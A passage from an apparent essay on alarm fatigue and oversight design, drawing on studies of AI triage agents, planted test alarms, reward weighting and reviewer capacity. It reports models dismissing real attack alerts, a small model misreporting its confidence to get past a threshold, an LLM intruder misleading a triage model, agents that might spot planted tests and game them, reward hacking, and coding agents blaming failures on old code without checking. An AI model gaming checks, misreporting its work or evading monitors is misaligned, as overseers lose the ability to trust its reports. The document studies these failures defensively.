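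In Canale's simulated company, language models that could close any alert closed every alert about many of the attacks. Canale therefore built a final version in which fixed rules act before the model. Severe signals from detection rules that rarely fire and alerts with a combined risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model judges only the remaining alerts and can close one only if it reports a confidence of at least 0.9.

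Canale tested this version on three two-day simulations with 209 attacks, of which the detectors found 127. The rules sent alerts about 102 of these to analysts whatever the model decided, so only 25 depended on the model. Gemini 4 erased none of the 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 a day to 5.8. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. On three new simulations, which Canale generated after settling the design, the model erased four of the 128 detected attacks, so the design does not prevent every erasure.

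The rules account for only part of the improvement. When Canale replayed the first three simulations without them, Gemini 4 erased four attacks and let through 3.3 false alarms a day. The rules kept those four attacks from being erased, but added about three false alarms for each one. Better alerts made a larger difference. In one simulation, the same model kept 37% of the attacks when it worked from the earlier fusion step, and 67% with a version that passes risk between linked people and machines.

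A rule also can't limit an agent that controls what the rule measures. When Canale replaced Gemini with a small, locally trained model, the model erased 15 of the 25 attacks. It stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, so the confidence requirement never stopped it. The remaining attacks still reached analysts because the model couldn't influence the risk scores or the severe signals that bypassed it.

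Canale also had a language model play an intruder who hid attacks behind cover stories, such as a fake ticket number in a request for emergency access. Within eight attempts, the intruder got the smaller Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have kept. Requiring high confidence and a risk below 0.9 reduced this to 30%. Against the final version with Gemini 4, the intruder failed to hide any of seven attacks. It got two of the targeted alerts closed, but those attacks had other alerts that the intruder couldn't edit.

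None of these rules can catch an attack that raises no alert, and 82 of the 209 attacks raised none. The final version caught 88% of attacks of types that existed when Canale tuned the detectors, but only 17% of attacks of types written later. Both figures were the same with or without Gemini 4.

Poor inputs can also make a serious alert look minor. Suppose a stolen account and the laptop it runs on each produce one signal with a weight of 0.7. If the system has a table that links the laptop to the account's owner, it combines the signals into a risk of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.91, and the alert goes to analysts. Without that table, the system may record two separate risks of 0.7, and the model can close both.

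Fixing these problems takes better detectors, not stricter rules. The usable detectors had missed bulk copying of data, so Canale added a check that compares each person's or service's activity with what is normal for that hour of the day. The check found 29 of 39 such attacks without adding false alarms, though Canale wrote it after seeing which attacks the system had missed.

### Random checks

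An agent that has stopped checking sensor B can't notice if the sensor's alarms become more reliable. A designer can prevent this by reserving part of the attention budget for alarms chosen at random. The apple-tasting rule that Brantley and colleagues used does something similar, but it makes extra checks less often as uneventful checks accumulate. That makes sense if the sensor never changes, but if it might change, the designer should set a fixed minimum rate.

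The table shows how long random checks would take to have a 95% chance of finding at least one real alarm from sensor B.

| Share of alarms that are real | Checks needed | Time at one check a day | Time at five checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (no change) | 2,995 | 8.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 1% | 299 | 299 days | 60 days |
| 5% | 59 | 59 days | 12 days |
| 20% | 14 | 14 days | 3 days |

Finding at least one real alarm in 59 checks is good evidence that precision has risen, because if it were still 0.1%, this would happen only about 6% of the time.

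The agent may miss many real alarms in the meantime. Sensor B gives 20 alarms a day, so if the agent checks k of them at random, each real alarm has a k in 20 chance of getting a check. The average number of real alarms it misses before it catches one is

(20 − k) / k

The number of real alarms the agent misses before finding one is 19 with one check a day and three with five. The sensor's precision doesn't affect this number, because when more alarms are real, the agent finds one sooner but also misses them faster. If each miss loses 10,000 units, 19 misses would lose 190,000, while the daily check displaces only 3 units of work on sensor A. Random checks can therefore correct a mistaken weight while displacing little work, but only if the agent can survive the misses.

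Random checks of alarms would have suited the Washington Metro, where hundreds of trains probably crossed the faulty circuit safely before the collision. If 100 trains a day crossed it, the circuit would have raised about 8% of all alarms in the five days before the collision. Checking five random alarms a day during that time would have had about an 88% chance of including one from that circuit. But each check would have needed the improved test, which the Metro's technicians didn't know about.

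### Planted alarms

When hazards are very rare, random checks seldom find a real alarm, so they can't quickly show whether the agent would respond to one. A designer can test the agent by planting realistic alarms. Many airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the image was a test. This addresses a known weakness in visual search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when, for example, 2% of images contained one than when 50% did.

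Planting one alarm a day at sensor B would keep even the forgetful agent, with a step size of 0.1, checking the sensor. After a rewarded check, it takes 56 false alarms in a row to make that agent stop, and at most 40 would occur between two planted alarms. This works only if the agent receives the same reward for checking a planted alarm as for a real one, and learns about the planted alarms it ignores. But the agent would then keep checking B even if the sensor broke and never gave another real alarm. Planted alarms make the agent follow the designer's opinion of the sensor, which might also be wrong.

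In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted targets on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. The students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either spread through the task or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students took about 8% longer to decide that a display had no target.

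In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit was greater for a letter the more often it appeared in the planted displays. Further experiments suggested that planted targets help by making that kind of target seem more common, not through the feedback alone. Planted gas leaks might therefore do little to improve an operator's response to overheating.

Planted alarms also work less well if people recognize them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the system had added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it had added the threat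 to a bag.

The airport's screeners normally found 88% of planted threats. If they recognized and caught every unrealistic one, they would have found only about 82% of the others, so the test would overstate their performance. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how realistic the images looked, not whether screeners exploited the flaws. The raters had also just spent an hour learning which flaws to look for.

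A software agent might recognize a planted alarm from an odd timestamp or a test account. If it earns a reward for answering planted alarms, training will favor learning such clues, and the agent could score perfectly while ignoring all other alarms. A designer can detect this by comparing how often the agent answers planted alarms with how often it answers ordinary ones that should look the same.

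### Heavier penalties for misses

Sometimes the agent ignores alarms because its reward favors doing so. This may be why reinforcement learning made Canale's small triage model close more attacks. Suppose that reviewing a harmless alert instead of closing it costs the agent g points, and closing a real one instead of reviewing it costs m points. The agent earns more by closing an alert whenever the chance that it is real is below

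g / (g + m)

In Canale's reward, m was only 1.5 times g, which put the threshold at 40%. A designer would have to make m 599 times g to get the pump room's threshold of 1 in 600.

But a heavier penalty may have no effect on the model's training, because GRPO compares the rewards for answers only within a group and divides by the spread of those rewards. The table extends the earlier example to other groups of answers, with a reward that depends only on the verdict.

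| Alert | The eight answers | Training score of the odd one out, penalty of 1 | Same, penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Seven reviews, one closure | −2.47 | −2.47 |
| Harmless | Seven closures, one review | −2.47 | −2.47 |
| Attack | Eight closures | No odd one out, so all score 0 | All score 0 |

In the first two rows, training treats a missed attack and a wasted review as equally bad, even if the designer meant one to be several times worse. In the last row, the model dismisses a real attack every time, so no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing. The penalty therefore has no effect on the attacks the model ignores most consistently.

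Leaving out the division would restore the difference between penalties. The single closure in the first row would then score −1.3 with a penalty of 1 and −4.8 with a penalty of 5, compared with −0.9 for the wasted review. This change wouldn't help when all eight answers are closures. For those alerts, the model needs examples of the right verdict, which supervised training provides. Canale gave one model two rounds of supervised training and no reinforcement learning. In the final system, that model erased none of the 25 attacks, but it let through 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 5.8 for Gemini 4.

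A designer could also keep the penalty out of training. The model would only estimate the chance that an alert is real, and a fixed rule would compare that estimate with the cost-loss threshold. Canale recommends calculating the model's confidence outside its written answer and calibrating it on alerts not used in training, but didn't test this.

### A separate channel for danger

An agent that sees only one overall score can't learn about a harm that the score leaves out. In EPO-Safe, Gallego compared an agent that received separate danger warnings with one that rewrote its rules using the visible score alone.

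In a task where the agent had to update a database, overwriting the whole structure gained 2 visible points for speed but lost 10 hidden points for destroying data. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned from the visible score alone, it typically ended with a visible score of 49 and a hidden score of 38. When it also received the warnings, it chose the safe method and scored 46 on both.

The boat race gave the most dramatic result. The agent without warnings began with the safe route, but its hidden score fell from 20 to 0 after one revision of its rules and to −10 after the next. Its visible score also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent seems to have become worse at the task by both measures. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the term doesn't fit well because it means raising the visible score at the expense of the real goal.

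Learning from the visible score didn't always make the agent less safe. In the whisky grid, the harmful item also made the agent fail its visible task, so the agent learned to avoid it without warnings. A separate channel matters most when the harm doesn't affect the visible score.

The comparison is also flawed because the agent without a danger channel read in its prompt after every run that there had been no safety warnings, even if it had done something dangerous. It was therefore falsely reassured as well as missing the warnings. A fairer test would leave that line out.

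The warnings didn't need much detail. In three of the grids, agents told only how many warnings each run had triggered eventually did as well as those told which step was dangerous, though sometimes a round later. In the boat race, an agent told only the number of warnings also fell to −10, but after 45 warnings it returned to the safe route in the next round.

Someone still has to supply the warnings. Gallego calculated them from the hidden score, which a real designer wouldn't have. The agent can also learn to discount a separate warning channel, as it did in two of the grids when Gallego added false warnings. The channel may therefore need a fixed rule or random checks to protect it.

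### Proof before dismissal

The coding agents that Wang and colleagues studied usually blamed failing tests on something other than their latest work, without testing that explanation. A designer could forbid an agent to call a failure "pre-existing" until it has run the same test on earlier versions of the code. The results would narrow down the cause:

| Code before the agent's first change | Code at the start of this stage | Likely meaning of a failure now |
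|---|---|---|
| Test passes | Test passes | The latest work broke something |
| Test passes | Test fails | The agent's own earlier work broke something |
| Test fails | Test fails | The fault is older, or the test covers a feature that didn't exist yet |

The last row leaves a loophole. A test for a new command always fails on the old code, which lacks that command. If a failure on the old code were enough to dismiss a test, an agent could dismiss every test of the feature it was supposed to build. The rule should excuse only failures in tests of older behavior.

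Some tests also fail at random. If a test does so 20% of the time, one run on the old code has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing the new code. Requiring three failures in a row reduces this to 0.8% but takes two more runs.

The rule would help with only a small share of broken code, because most broken stages ended on a passing test. In 713 stages, a test failed earlier but the last one passed, and only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behavior. A designer would also need to make agents rerun checks from earlier stages before they accept a pass.

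The same principle helped in the security tests by Tsegai and colleagues. The system that required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it missed few attacks.

### Passing alarms to people

If an agent can't safely judge an alarm, it can pass it to a person. But each alarm takes some of that person's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that escalating more can therefore make a system less safe.

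Part of the evidence comes from a real guard, a program that scored the risk of 125 actions proposed by a coding agent. Turan had labeled the actions by hand and chosen many hard cases. To catch every dangerous action, the guard had to send nearly all the safe ones to a person as well. Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Human reviewers might disagree more or less.

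The claim about safety comes from a simulation. Turan assumed that a reviewer catches every danger up to a certain number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before tiredness sets in | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when escalating everything |
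|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, an extra review can do harm because it tires the reviewer for later ones. Suppose ten dangerous actions are still to come and the reviewer is now 80% reliable. One more review lowers the chance of catching each of the ten by two percentage points, so the reviewer catches 0.2 fewer of them on average. The guard should therefore escalate another action only if it has more than a 25% chance of being dangerous (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2).

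An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of harmless actions let the attack through 40% of the time when it came after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until about 100 harmless actions had passed.

Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to real reviewers. In the Swedish hospital recordings, a heavier load hardly delayed responses to serious alarms, which suggests a milder effect for those alarms. Staff there could see which alarms were severe, while Turan's simulated reviewer becomes equally careless about everything. Marking the most serious alarms might therefore prevent much of the harm, although the hospital study measured how quickly staff responded, not whether they made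 the right decision.

Reviewer fatigue could also weaken Canale's fixed rules. Canale counts an attack as kept if an alert about it reaches the analysts, whether or not they would recognize the attack. The final version with Gemini 4 sent them about 124 alerts a day, so a tired team might still miss some attacks.

### The cost of forced checks

One objection to these remedies is that forcing an agent to answer unreliable alarms wastes its time on false ones. If a plant required the agent to check every alarm from sensors A and B, the checks would take 15 hours a day, and the agent has only 10. It would still have to skip some alarms, and if it skipped them at random, it would avert about 213 units a day instead of the 260 it would avert under the best plan.

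The objection is much weaker if the rule covers only alarms that guard against irreversible losses. The agent must then spend five hours checking all of B's alarms and can spend the other five as it likes. If B is as useful as in the original example, this is already the best plan. If B is worthless, the rule wastes 60 units a day. Checking one real alarm from B averts a loss of 10,000 units, so the rule is worthwhile if B gives a real alarm at least once every 167 days. If a miss would destroy the plant, the rule can be worthwhile even when real alarms are much rarer.

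The list of protected alarms has to stay short, because a ten-hour budget can cover only two sensors like B. Managers will have reasons to add their own sensors, but a third would make the rule impossible to follow. The designer can leave out a sensor if an independent backup, such as the pump room's automatic valve, would prevent the loss. Alarms like the Soviet missile warning don't belong on the list either, at least if the required response is to act on the warning, though the rule could still require somebody to look for more evidence.

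A rule can also require less than a full check of every alarm. If each alarm gets the one-minute look described earlier, and only those it doesn't clear get a full check, each sensor like B would take about 80 minutes a day instead of five hours, so ten hours would cover seven such sensors. But the quick look wrongly clears one real alarm in 20, so a plant that couldn't survive a single miss should fully check every alarm.
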